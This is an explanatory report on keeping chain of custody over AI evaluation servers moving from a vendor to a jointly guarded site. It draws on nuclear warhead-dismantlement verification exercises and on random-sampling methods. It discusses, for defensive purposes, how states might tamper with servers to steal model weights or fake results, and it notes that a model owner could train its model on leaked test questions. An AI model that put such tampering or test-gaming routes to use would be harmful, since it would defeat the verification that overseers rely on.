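# Chain of custody for AI evaluation hardware, from the chip vendor to a jointly guarded site

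## What has to be protected between the vendor and the site

Chain of custody for AI evaluation hardware is a set of procedures that two rival states could use to check that a group of servers are the ones they chose and that nobody has altered them since. One state would use the servers to test the other's AI model. There is no public record of two states shipping AI servers in this way. The closest tested practice comes from research on verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads, and the rest has only been proposed.

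Evaluation hardware would need protection under an agreement to limit what AI models may do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that a frontier model must be tested for how far it would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the tests show an unmanageable risk, the owner has to deal with it before releasing the model at scale. Anyone who has tampered with the computers that run these tests may be able to copy the model or fake the result.

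### Two states and one set of servers

Suppose State A, the model owner, has a model built by one of its companies, and State B, the evaluating state, will test it and rely on the results. The two states do not trust each other, so A will not send the model to B's data centre, and B will not accept results from A's. They therefore buy new servers, with the associated network equipment and storage, from a commercial vendor and install everything at a jointly guarded site, which neither state can enter alone.

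The model owner fears that a server with a hidden function might leak the model's weights by storing them or sending them out. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The evaluating state fears that a server might make a dangerous model look safe.

These fears may not be equally serious. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that a state submitting a secret military model to fairly generic rules has much more to lose from theft than the state checking it. The paper also describes a case where both states have secrets, because the evaluating state's tests are costly and sensitive. A model owner that learned the test questions in advance could train its model to pass. For most of what follows, considering each state's main fear is enough, but the evaluating state may also have secrets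 to protect.

### Certification and authentication

Arms-control specialists already have terms for the work that addresses these fears. The NNSA, which manages the US nuclear stockpile, defines them in a joint report with the United Kingdom on the two countries' technical cooperation from 2000 to 2015.

*Authentication* is how the monitoring party gains confidence that the equipment's reports reflect the true state of the item under inspection. That party must also be satisfied that the equipment "has not been altered, removed, or replaced" and always gives accurate, reproducible results. *Certification* is how the monitored party assures itself that the equipment meets its safety and security requirements and will not reveal classified or proliferation-sensitive information to the monitoring party.

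The definitions largely carry over to AI servers, with the evaluating state authenticating them and the model owner certifying them. The difference is that the model owner doesn't have the advantage of being the host at a jointly guarded site. In a warhead inspection, the monitored party is normally the host, with its own guards on its own territory.

*Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a 2019 paper by Brotz of the US weapons laboratory Sandia, reduces both processes to one test, which is whether the equipment has the agreed functions and no others. Showing that it has no others is much harder, because it means looking everywhere an extra function could be.

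The two processes also interfere with each other, as a joint US–UK warhead exercise showed in 2011. If the model owner takes the servers to a closed laboratory to certify them, the evaluating state can't be sure what else happened there. If the state then takes them away for its own checks, the model owner has the same worry. Harack and colleagues argue that no fixed order of turns solves this, and propose a "hardware verification facility" where both sides test the equipment in each other's presence.

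They do allow one way of taking turns, in which a random process, such as radioactive decay, would decide the order of testing in a phase with no set end. Neither side could then count on being the last to hold the equipment, so anyone who altered it would run a serious risk of the other side testing it again. This works only if the tests would catch the alteration and are quick and cheap. Tests on a full rack of AI servers are unlikely to be quick or cheap.

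### What a chain of custody is

A chain of custody is a record that an item is the same one, unaltered, from one point to another. The other party must be able to examine the record for itself, and the record can have no gaps, since an unwatched hour may be long enough for a swap. The chain only protects against changes after the first point, so a server that was already bad there will still be bad when it arrives.

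The AI literature also uses "chain of custody" in a looser sense. Baker and colleagues use it to mean checking where random samples of AI chips are and who owns them, from manufacture to destruction, so that nobody can assemble a large undeclared cluster. This tracking can confirm that a chip is in the right building with the right owner, but not that nobody has opened the server around it.

Custody relies mainly on tamper evidence rather than tamper resistance. Harack and colleagues use *tamper-resistant* for hardware that is difficult, slow and expensive to modify, and *tamper-evident* for hardware that nobody can modify without leaving a trace. A seal on a crate does not keep anyone out, but it should show that someone got in. Harack and colleagues warn that both properties are very hard to achieve against a state with time and money to spend, which is a good reason to have people watch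 the crate as well.

Guarding the site after installation is a separate task. Guards and cameras keep the hardware in whatever condition it was in when they started, so if someone altered a server the day before, it will stay altered.

### The last party to have had sole control

Who provided the servers determines which state has the harder job of checking them. The invoice doesn't reliably show who provided them, because under Brotz's rule, treaty equipment bought off the shelf counts as provided by the last party that had sole control of it. If a host buys commercial equipment and has it ready before the inspectors arrive, the host counts as the provider, whichever company made it.

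Brotz leaves "sole control" undefined. A workable definition is any period when one party could reach the item without the other being able to notice.

Suppose a truck carrying a server reaches the border late, and the crate spends the night in a warehouse that belongs to the model owner's side while the evaluating state's escort sleeps at a hotel. Under the rule, the evaluating state must then authenticate the server as if its rival had supplied it, even if the crate looks unchanged in the morning and there is no evidence that anyone touched it. The warehouse's log and camera footage don't change this, because the model owner's side controls both. If the warehouse had belonged to the evaluating state, the model owner would have had to certify the server instead, because the evaluating state could have fitted it with a way of copying the weights.

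If the evaluating state fitted a seal before its escort left, whether the model owner still had sole control depends on whether the owner could have defeated the seal and restored it without leaving a trace. Applying the rule therefore requires a judgement about the quality of the seal rather than a simple yes or no.

The rule as Brotz words it does not settle what to do when both sides have had sole control of the server. Suppose the server spends Monday night in the model owner's warehouse and Tuesday night in the evaluating state's. The rule makes the evaluating state the supplier, and the model owner has to certify. But any change the model owner made on Monday may still be in the server. With advanced chips, the evaluating state can't use Tuesday to check or replace every part, because, according to Harack and colleagues, no non-destructive technique can image the tens of billions of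 transistors in a leading-edge chip. For AI servers it therefore seems safer to count every period of sole control, not just the last one.

The same reasoning applies to the vendor, which has sole custody of the servers until the two states arrive. In the 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes that, in the worst case, a government and all its domestic companies collude. Under that assumption, a new server from a vendor based in one of the two states already counts as that state's equipment. Buying commercially removes this problem only if the vendor belongs to neither side or cannot know which units the states will use.

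### What is in the crate

In late 2026, buyers purchase hardware for serious AI work by the whole rack. One example is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA lists as in full production. According to NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet, it combines 72 Rubin GPUs, the accelerators that do most of the computation when running a model, with 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors. The rack also contains network cards and data-processing units (network cards with their own processors).

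The cabinet in GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* measures 1.2 by 0.6 metres and stands 2.3 metres high. Particle News' *Nvidia details Vera Rubin AI rack with 10x performance per watt* reports that the rack weighs nearly two tons and contains roughly 1.3 million components from more than 80 suppliers in at least 20 countries. NVIDIA counts 1,296 chips in a rack, including only its own chips and the stacked memory that serves the GPUs.

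A shipment might not be large. The GPUs in one rack have a total of 20.7 terabytes of memory. A model of two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 2 terabytes, so a single rack could hold about ten copies. Many tests would need only a few racks, plus storage and network switches, though long or heavily parallel tests would need more.

Most of the electronics in the cabinet sit in trays that slide out. GIGABYTE lists 18 compute trays, nine trays of switches for NVLink (the link that lets the GPUs work as one machine), two management switches, four power shelves, a bus bar that distributes the current, and four cartridges of NVLink cable. NVIDIA advertises the trays as free of internal cables and hoses, and says the design makes assembly and servicing 18 times faster than in the previous generation. Technicians can swap a switch tray while the rack is running. The features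 that make servicing easier also make it easier to exchange a tray illicitly during a short stop. A record that identifies only the cabinet would not reveal the exchange, so the states have to identify at least the trays, and probably the boards and drives in them.

Firmware, the low-level software stored in a device's own chips, also needs protection because it runs before the operating system. NVIDIA's *DGX GB300 Previous Releases* lists the firmware versions for a rack of the preceding generation. The number listed is a fair guide to the number for the newer GB300 rack, which Lenovo's *Rack front view* shows also has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays.

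| Unit | Number in a Vera Rubin rack | Versions listed for the GB300 equivalent | Where the software sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tray | 18 | 10 | GPUs, CPU start-up code, management controllers, programmable logic, network cards, chips that check other firmware |
| NVLink switch tray | 9 | 9 | Management controller, start-up code, programmable logic, checking chips, the switch's operating system |
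| Power shelf | 4 | 4 | Power supplies and shelf controllers, each from two makers |

Each compute tray has four GPUs, each with its own copy of the firmware. Counting one copy of everything else, a tray holds 13 pieces of firmware, and the rack's compute trays hold 234. The switch trays add at least 81 pieces of firmware and switch software, bringing the rack's total to more than 300 without the power shelves. The true figure is certainly higher. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 25.12.1*, which covers a smaller server, also lists solid-state drives, internal data switches and a security chip, with parts from Broadcom, Intel, Micron and others.

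The management controllers deserve particular attention because they let an operator control the machine remotely, even when its operating system is not running. They are small computers that run independently of the main processors, and an inspector who examined only the GPUs would miss them.

Firmware is hard to protect in custody because someone may be able to change it without opening anything. NVIDIA documents standard software tools for updating the compute trays. The correct version also changes over time. The start-up firmware for the GB300 was 2.05.13 in the older list and 2.05.21 in NVIDIA's *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (2026), exported in July. The two states would have to agree on which version counts as unaltered before they could check for it. Brotz writes more generally that people can gain trust in simple equipment by looking at it or X-raying it, but that programmable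 parts need other methods.

### What the AI proposals ask for

Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that could analyse monitoring data from AI data centres or run safety evaluations on declared models. The verifying side provides the chips and other equipment, physically secures them and operates them. The side under inspection controls the cluster's communications and supervises its use. It can disconnect wires, block electromagnetic signals (perhaps with a large metal enclosure) and check that nobody leaves with a storage device.

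Under the sole-control rule, this is openly the evaluating state's equipment. The model owner stops trying to prove that the chips are clean and relies on the physical containment around them. It is then mostly the evaluating state that needs chain of custody, because it must know that nobody swapped its equipment on the way into a room that its rival helps to control. It is a lot to ask of the model owner to load its weights onto its rival's machines and trust that nothing gets out.

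The proposal from Harack and colleagues is closer to the case of A and B. A third state or an international institution controls their "neutral mutually verified data center", and both rivals verify and monitor it. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves unless both rivals agree, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory devices on its own. Both rivals need the chain of custody, because neither should ever have had the hardware to itself.

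Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start at once, but they say the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. For the equipment inside the site, they point to established methods of showing that it matches a declared list, with an intensive inspector presence at the start. They do not describe how the equipment should get from the vendor to the site.

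Cankaya's working paper leaves the same gap, because it traces a request through a system that is already live and says that specifying a secure set-up is out of scope. It does warn that an attacker who cannot break the running system may target the supply chain or the construction work instead, and that a full design must secure each step of the hardware's life. Cankaya expects physical security and randomly sampled inspections to be the main defences.

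### The links in order

Combining these demands with the sole-control rule gives a chain of six links. No treaty or published standard lays it out in this form.

1. **The vendor's stock.** The states and the vendor fix the lot, the listed set of servers from which the choice will come. Up to this point the vendor has had sole control.
2. **The random choice.** Both states take part in a draw that decides which units go to the site and which go to teardown, where inspectors take them apart and often destroy them. A party that could predict or steer the draw could get an altered unit through.
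3. **Packing and sealing.** Both states record the identity of each unit and its trays, and fit their seals. Anyone could later exchange a part that they failed to record.
4. **The journey.** Escorts from both states stay with the crates. Loading docks, customs sheds, changes of vehicle and overnight stops are where one side is most likely to find itself alone with them.
5. **Arrival.** Both states compare seals, parts and firmware with the earlier records, before any weights or test questions go near the machines.
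6. **Installation.** Technicians connect power, cooling and network cables, and may load new firmware. This link is easy to underrate, because people with tools are supposed to be touching the hardware. It ends when the joint guard takes over, with no interval between.

Spare parts need the same protection as the original hardware. Harack and colleagues note that AI chips often develop faults and that operators will want to replace them quickly, so a replacement tray that arrives a year later needs its own chain of custody.

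## Custody and trusted equipment in warhead-dismantlement research

Nobody has tried the six links on servers, but several governments have tried something similar on mock nuclear weapons. When a state promises to dismantle a warhead, foreign inspectors want to know that the parts leaving the workshop come from the object that went in. They can't watch the work, because seeing inside a warhead could help them learn how to build one, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids spreading that knowledge. So they track a closed box, using equipment that both sides must trust. Much of the practical experience comes from two programmes, one run by the UK and Norway from 2007 and the other by the US and the UK from 2000.

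### Following a mock bomb

*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a working paper by the two governments for an NPT review conference, describes an exercise between two invented countries. Torland, which had nuclear weapons, announced that it would dismantle its ten remaining "Odin" bombs and invited Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to verify the work on one of them. The partners swapped roles to keep real weapons knowledge out of the exercise, so Norwegians played Torland and the British played the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. The inspectors toured the site and negotiated in December 2008, then returned in June 2009 for the dismantlement, which took several days.

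Before the work began, the inspectors swept the dismantlement area with radiation monitors, in case Torland had hidden a radioactive source there, and then put seals on the inside of the rooms. After that, they checked every person, tool and container that went in or out, except the sealed containers that Torland declared to hold the weapon or its parts. Torland's staff took the bomb apart out of the inspectors' sight. At agreed points they presented the pit, the bomb's notional fissile core, each time in a different sealed container. The inspectors took measurements to confirm that the pit's container gave off the agreed radiation and that the others gave off none. The pit spent each night in a secured store. The inspectors swept the rooms again at the end.

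Torland supplied all the equipment for the high-security area, including the seals, so it could in principle have replaced a broken seal with a new one. To detect such a swap, the inspectors added a dab of glitter in adhesive to each seal and photographed the random pattern. They later compared photographs on their own computers, in an office outside the secure area.

After the December 2008 visit, the team concluded that maintaining custody requires both measurements and seals (UK-Norway Initiative, *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*, 2009). The slides don't explain why, but the exercise shows the reason. A seal can show that nobody has opened a container, but inspectors need a measurement to establish what is inside, and a measurement alone cannot show where the object has been. Each time Torland's staff opened a container out of sight,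 the inspectors needed to measure the contents again before a new seal was useful. Inspectors would likewise need a new measurement if a customs officer opened a crate of servers.

The practical problems were mostly mundane. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, others were placed where they were hard to photograph well, and there were so many that fitting and checking them took a long time. The inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal to their satisfaction, which is discouraging for anyone planning to send servers by road. They also felt that they had started sealing too quickly and should first have thought about how someone might get around the seals.

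VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in verification, sent observers. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, an account of the exercise by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, reports that the inspectors found some seals disturbed. Camera footage showed that an unbriefed employee had pulled on a door. The inspectors had insisted on two lines of defence at every point, and because the footage explained the disturbed seals, they did not have to accuse their host. The cameras were notional, meaning that the players pretended to have them. The episode is therefore a good argument for keeping a second record, but it doesn't show how well real cameras would work.

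Torland also had too few staff. They were meant to take all the measurements while the inspectors watched, but after a misunderstanding the inspectors took them all, at times without an escort. In a real inspection, that would have been a serious lapse in the host's security. Two states escorting a truck together would each need enough people to watch both the crates and the other state's team.

At the end of the exercise, the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the whole process, but they could not confirm that the original object was an Odin bomb. Specialists call this the initialization problem, and none of the measures solved it. Documents about the bomb's history helped a little, though a host can forge them.

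That high confidence should be discounted somewhat. As Cliff and colleagues point out, nobody in the exercise tried to cheat Luvania's inspectors, whereas the US had included evasion in Field Test 34, which it ran alone in 1967. There was also a diplomatic interest in success. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019), a study from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), treats this research as an important part of British disarmament diplomacy.

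### A host who doesn't help

The planners made the next exercise, in December 2010, less friendly. They held it at a site of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds Britain's warheads, in a low-security building fitted out with mock checkpoints. This time the British played Torland and the Norwegians inspected. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's report on the exercise, *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative*, the planners described Torland as inexperienced with inspections, reactive, and concerned with security above all.

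Torland refused to hand over maps or explain how the weapon's container was built. It would not let the inspectors see any of the transport or learn the timetable. It allowed four inspectors at a time into the storage building, for at most 75 minutes. The inspectors took "the facility" to mean the room with the container in it, while Torland meant the whole building, including the area where visitors changed into protective clothing. The inspectors therefore spent much of the 75 minutes changing clothes.

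The seals are the part of this exercise that matters most for servers. Torland insisted on supplying and fitting them, and the Norwegians wanted some reason to trust them, so the two sides agreed to select them at random. Torland laid out seals of an agreed type, and the inspectors picked two sets. They took one set off site for analysis, which destroyed it. Torland carried the other set in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors kept in view until Torland's staff fitted the seals and an inspector checked them.

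The draw worked, but both sides lost sight of the bag at points between the selection and the fitting. Torland could have swapped the seals at those points, and the clean results from the destroyed set would then have been no evidence about the seals on the container. This happened with a few seals in a bag, carried within one site for part of a day by people who knew they were supposed to be watching. Keeping several racks in view across a border would be much harder.

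The inspectors met their objectives, but compared with the earlier exercises, they had little confidence in what they had learned. Norway and the UK concluded that a cooperative host makes inspection much easier. Rival states should probably plan for a less cooperative host, like the one in the 2010 exercise.

### A measuring device that both sides built

The inspectors in 2009 could not read the radiation measurements directly, because full readings from a real warhead would reveal secrets about its design. Norway and the UK had jointly designed an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and displays only an agreed result. AWE built one copy and two Norwegian institutes built another.

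A germanium detector picked up gamma rays from the container. An electronic unit compared their energies with those of the declared material, lit a green lamp for a match or a red one for a failure, and then deleted the data. The inspectors used the device successfully four times in June 2009.

The device appealed to the host because it revealed only the colour of a lamp. But a lamp is easy to fake, and an inspector who sees nothing else needs a strong reason to believe it. The project therefore let both sides design the device and kept it simple. Its early assumptions, in the 2009 slides, were that the parties would trust only a jointly developed solution and that complex computing would be hard to authenticate. The team added that even a successful authentication would be difficult to prove to decision-makers who lacked technical training.

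The electronics were ordinary commercial parts in removable modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module with a spare, then thoroughly examine the one removed. A host who had tampered with a module therefore risked the inspectors taking it to their laboratory. After use, the inspectors could take every module except the one that had processed the data.

The 2009 device could only detect radioactive cobalt, which is not enough to identify a bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) covers the next five years, when the team moved on to plutonium. The improved device tested whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold, so that a host could show that its plutonium was "weapons grade" without revealing the exact composition. The team tried it on samples of hundreds of grams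 at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, made the analysis more accurate, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014.

It also wrote the software in two languages to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One was Ada, a high-level language that a compiler translates into the binary code the processor runs. The other was assembly code, which is tedious to write but much closer to that binary code. By 2015 the partners had both versions running the same analysis, but had not said which was easier to authenticate.

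The team called the device a research tool and said that several factors would make it challenging to use in a real inspection. Laboratory tests could give the rates of false passes and false failures for known samples, but the team was still working out how to interpret a green light for an unknown object in the field. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The UK - Norway Initiative*, delegates from twelve states without nuclear weapons and from the US had widely accepted at a 2011 workshop in London that "jointly trustable systems" still needed major technological development.

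Joint design did not remove the need for custody either, because an inspector can't tell from a device's drawings whether the copy on the table matches them. In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom wrote that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and then keeping custody of it, are elaborate and time-consuming. They concluded from the 2010 exercise that the host's arrangements for controlling inspectors must also cover equipment, from its arrival to its retrieval.

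The same paper distinguishes trust, which is what one side believes about the other's intentions, from confidence, which is what it can judge from evidence. The partners warned that people who get on well may mistake trust for confidence. In 2009 the two teams became friendlier as the days went by. Escorts who spend a week together in a truck will probably become friendlier too, so their procedures shouldn't rely on anyone staying suspicious.

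### The US–UK exercises

The American and British programme could go further and include practice on real warheads, because a 1958 agreement allows the two countries to exchange classified nuclear information. If a protective technique failed in a test, the secret reached only people authorised to have it.

In September 2008, participants in an exercise called PG tried to keep custody of two warheads, one based on uranium and one on plutonium, through dismantlement at AWE's Burghfield plant. The continuous video surveillance was imaginary, and in place of an information barrier, a physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory read the measurements himself and passed on only the permitted answer.

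One finding of the two-week monitoring visit, according to NNSA, was that teams have to pass information carefully between shifts. A small scratch beside a seal is suspicious only to someone who knows it wasn't there that morning. The participants also recommended alignment tools for the camera, so that every photograph of a seal shows it from the same angle. A long journey with servers would involve many shift handovers, and under the sole-control rule a careless one could count as a break in custody.

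The Warhead Monitored Dismantlement exercise of November 2011 was more ambitious. The two countries spent the 18 months beforehand playing fictional states negotiating an agreement. They argued over what the monitors could do, arranged a familiarisation visit, and set up joint working groups on custody and on measurement. Monitors then followed the dismantlement of a realistic mock-up, with real fissile material and simulated explosives, in a working British nuclear facility.

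That is a long time to prepare for one exercise between close allies. If two rivals negotiated over a particular server model, the vendor might replace it before they finished. It seems wiser to agree on the general procedure early and leave the parts list and firmware versions to an annex that technical staff can update.

For the dismantlement itself, the teams used a system called "Room-within-a-Room". They put up a temporary barrier around the work and controlled everything that crossed it, instead of trying to make the whole building trustworthy. Cameras watched the area, and seals and tamper-indicating panels would show whether anyone had come through the barrier. Unique identifiers made it harder to swap one item for another, and radiation portals checked for fissile material entering or leaving. These measures were meant to account for each item and give the monitors confidence that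 nobody had diverted or substituted the material.

This idea seems useful for servers because it does not require either state to own or trust the building. A vendor's warehouse will hold other customers' goods and employ staff whom neither state has vetted. The states could put a temporary enclosure around the packing area while the rest of the warehouse operates as usual.

The monitors had to protect their own equipment as well. The British had developed a tamper-indicating enclosure for a surveillance camera, and the Americans had developed one that used optical fibre. The teams used versions of both in 2011 and afterwards listed such enclosures as needing more work.

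### The portal monitor

The 2011 exercise also showed the conflict between certification and authentication. At a 2014 workshop at Sandia, American and British specialists reviewed what had and had not worked, and discussed joint development at length as a way to resolve the conflict.

The two countries could try it on the Portal Monitor for Arms Control, which they had begun to design in 2013. This is a gateway that detects small quantities of fissile material on anything that passes through it. The host had to be able to certify it for use inside a nuclear facility, and the monitoring side had to be able to authenticate it. NNSA gives two reasons for designing it together. Neither side has to work with an unfamiliar machine, and the designers can include features for both certification and authentication from the start, so nobody has to authenticate a system that someone else built purely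 for certification.

When NNSA reported on the first 15 years of cooperation, the two countries had not yet demonstrated the portal monitor in a weapons facility. Joint development was therefore a promising response to the conflict, but unproven in such a facility. They were also trying it on a fairly simple machine.

### Exercises since 2015

The two programmes more or less merged in 2015, when the US, the UK, Norway and Sweden formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. The partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) says that the four countries' work builds on both earlier sets of exercises.

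*Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019) describes their first joint exercise, LETTERPRESS, as a role-playing simulation in the field. It took place in 2017 at RAF Honington, a former British weapons base (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program*, 2017). The organisers wanted a realistic, repeatable exercise, with representative objects that would reveal no weapons secrets. Smartt's *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS* describes the custody technologies the players might use. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the partners then split their work into verification strategies and verification technologies, with programmes running to 2022.

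The Quad has since held another exercise, with about 40 participants, at a disused facility at Sandia. DSA, Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority, described it as recent in October 2024. Earlier exercises had concentrated on individual inspections, and this one added continuous monitoring to check that a state was not secretly making or maintaining weapons at the site. For AI hardware, this is more like guarding installed servers than delivering them.

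A larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), has worked in parallel. It is a coalition of 25 countries led by the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, according to NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*. NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report* lists five practical exercises and technology demonstrations between March 2018 and December 2019. Germany and France hosted one of them, a dismantlement exercise called NuDiVe, in 2019 and repeated it at Jülich in April 2022. According to the IPNDV documentation for the repeat, the first exercise focused on procedures and how participants dealt with one another, and the organisers added more advanced verification technology in 2022.

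The part of the partnership's work most similar to shipping servers is its work on transport. At a tabletop exercise in Brussels in June 2022, more than 50 people from 19 countries examined how inspectors might verify the transport and long-term storage of warheads, NTI reported. The participants discussed a shipment but did not carry one out.

### Where a server is easier than a warhead

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear specialists Panda and James McKeon complain that people working on AI often move freely between two kinds of nuclear verification: the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on civilian nuclear programmes, and arms control between states. Evaluation hardware belongs with arms control. The details of the comparison with warheads still need checking, and several of them favour the server.

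Unlike a warhead, which is secret for as long as it exists, a new server holds no state secrets until someone loads the model or the tests. Until then, inspectors from both states can open it, photograph and X-ray the boards, and read out the firmware without an information barrier. The vendor may object, since its chip designs and source code are trade secrets. But states can pay or negotiate for access to trade secrets, which they cannot do for information the NPT restricts.

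The owner of a warhead also makes it, and inspectors have little to compare it with. One method NNSA describes is to measure a warhead that is very likely to be genuine, such as one deployed on a missile, and use the reading as a template for the rest. Good templates should be easier to find for servers, because the vendor makes many units of the same model and the states could borrow one from a customer who bought it before anyone had heard of the agreement. This would not fully solve the initialization problem, because a vendor that had altered every unit would have altered the borrowed one too.

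Most of Torland's power in 2010 came from being the host, since it decided who came in, for how long, and with what equipment. At a jointly guarded site, neither state has that power. Delegates at the 2011 workshop considered a purpose-built site for dismantling warheads and thought the cost would very probably be prohibitive, but two states that want to test AI models together will have to pay for a site anyway. Before the hardware reaches that site, however, it passes through the vendor's warehouse, roads and customs sheds, which all lie on somebody's territory, so one state may again be the other's guest.

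The most useful difference from warheads is that inspectors can destroy some servers to gain confidence in the rest. Nobody would let them do this with warheads, but servers are expensive yet replaceable, like the seals of 2010 on a much larger scale.

### Where it is harder

The plutonium in a warhead, however, constantly emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, which are hard to imitate. An altered server has no comparable signature, and it can weigh the same, look the same and pass the same tests as an unaltered one. If custody requires both seals and measurements, measurement is the weaker of the two for servers.

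The boundary around a server is also harder to police. Radiation portals suited Room-within-a-Room because a thief would have had to carry fissile material through one, whereas someone can alter firmware through a network cable without carrying anything. The cameras, panels and seals would still be useful, but the states would need to replace the radiation portal with strict control over cables, radio signals and anything that can store data.

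NNSA discusses a related difficulty with warheads. To show that all the fissile material is in one container, inspectors can look for it everywhere else, but they must be able to define "everywhere" and measure it. This means checking a room and a few boxes for a warhead, but every chip and every piece of firmware for a server.

### The closer parallel

The server's job is much more like the information barrier's, although these comparisons treat the server as the object in the box. The server takes in one state's secrets and produces a result the other state relies on, so it needs both certification and authentication.

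| | Warhead | Information barrier | AI server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The state under inspection | Both states | A commercial vendor |
| What is secret | The design and materials | The measurement, until the device deletes it | The weights and tests, once someone loads them |
| What inspectors can take apart | Nothing | Any module before use, most of them afterwards | Any unit, until it holds a secret |
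| What inspectors rely on | Its radiation | A green or red light | Detailed test results |

The researchers practised far more on the items being inspected than on the inspection equipment. They followed mock bombs and real warheads for days at a time, with mostly encouraging results. In 2009 they only pretended to authenticate the inspection equipment, because doing it properly was too difficult. In 2010 they tried a small version with seals and lost sight of the bag. In 2011 they used authentication procedures and found that these conflicted with certification. The nuclear record is therefore weakest on inspection equipment, which is the kind of item a server most resembles.

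A server is also a harder case than the information barrier. It has to hold the weights for as long as the tests last, whereas the barrier deleted its data at once. Its results carry much more information than a coloured lamp, so a secret could more easily leak through them. Once the server has held the weights, the model owner will not want the evaluating state to take away its memory or storage for examination, just as inspectors could not take the barrier's data-processing module after use.

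The main remedy from the warhead research was for both sides to design the equipment together and keep it simple. Two states could do that for the seals, the cameras and the enclosure around the racks, but not realistically for a leading AI chip, which they have to buy as the vendor makes it. The Norwegian inspectors of 2010 faced a similar problem when they had to use seals that Torland supplied. They chose seals at random, destroyed some of the ones they had chosen, and tried to keep the rest in sight.

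## Choosing servers at random from the vendor's stock

The Norwegians' draw for seals was a small version of a method that researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had proposed for whole measuring systems. If several copies of a machine are identical and nobody can predict which one the inspectors will use, taking one apart gives them evidence about the others.

### The Los Alamos procedure

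The starting point for MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, is that the host and the monitoring party both want to be the last to examine the equipment in private. "Who gets it last?" is the heading of one of the slides that MacArthur and colleagues prepared for the same conference. Their answer has six steps:

1. Both sides design the system together and share as much of the building and testing as they can. Each keeps an identical "gold copy".
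2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The monitoring party picks one copy at random for the inspection and one or more to take home. The rest go into storage under joint seal, as spares.
4. The monitoring party examines its copy in its own laboratory, with any test it likes.
5. Both sides test the selected system together at the host's facility.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host is satisfied because it certified every copy before the choice. The monitoring party gains confidence because a host that had rigged some of the copies could not know which one would go to a foreign laboratory. Neither side has to give the other the working copy for a final private inspection.

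The host still has to keep custody from certification until the inspection. From the moment of choice, the monitoring party still has to watch both the copy for the inspection and the copy on its way to the laboratory. In an earlier paper, *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn against treating the method as a panacea. Random selection moves the authentication problem to another place and time, where inspectors have better access, but knowing that nothing has changed since the choice becomes more important.

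The procedure was a proposal, and MacArthur and colleagues acknowledged that much work remained. A project called AVNG had only partly demonstrated joint development. The researchers wrote that people often invoke random selection although its "operational practicalities are not well understood". They also assumed that both parties were committed to the agreement and left the other case out of scope, but two rivals testing each other's AI models can't make that assumption.

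### What changes when the states buy the servers

Without joint design, the first step is only to choose a commercial model and agree on its parts and firmware. This is a loss because buyers have to rely on the vendor for much of what joint designers would know about each component's purpose. Harack and colleagues expect that inspectors could verify some hardware directly, but that other hardware would have to be created cooperatively. A leading AI chip is probably in the second group.

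The second step assumes a host, and a jointly guarded site doesn't have one. If the model owner took the whole lot away to certify it, the owner would have sole control of every unit during that time, and the evaluating state would again have to authenticate its rival's equipment. It seems better to give neither state private access to the servers before the random draw, and to give both states units to take apart afterwards.

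Without private certification, the model owner would also have to rely on a sample, and would be loading its weights onto machines that are only probably clean. This falls short of what the host requires in the Los Alamos scheme. MacArthur and colleagues write that the host requires total confidence in certification, while the monitoring party requires only "appropriate" confidence in authentication.

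In one possible adapted procedure, staff from both states and the vendor list every unit in the lot, with the serial numbers of its cabinet and trays, and all three parties sign the list. From then on, both states watch the lot, and nobody works on it. The draw takes place as soon as possible, preferably the same day, and assigns each unit to one of five groups: use at the site, teardown by the model owner, teardown by the evaluating state, spares under joint seal, and return to the vendor.

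The states have to freeze the list before they draw. If they drew first, someone who knew that units 7 and 19 were going to the site could arrange for altered servers to carry those numbers. Leaving the list open would be nearly as bad, because the vendor could withdraw an altered unit once it saw that the unit was going to a laboratory.

The units must also be alike, since taking one apart shows little about another with different components. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, recommended that security-critical devices come from a single manufacturing lot when practical, to simplify inspection. That may be hard with AI racks, where even the power supplies can come from two makers. The list should record such variants, and the states should draw a separate random sample from each.

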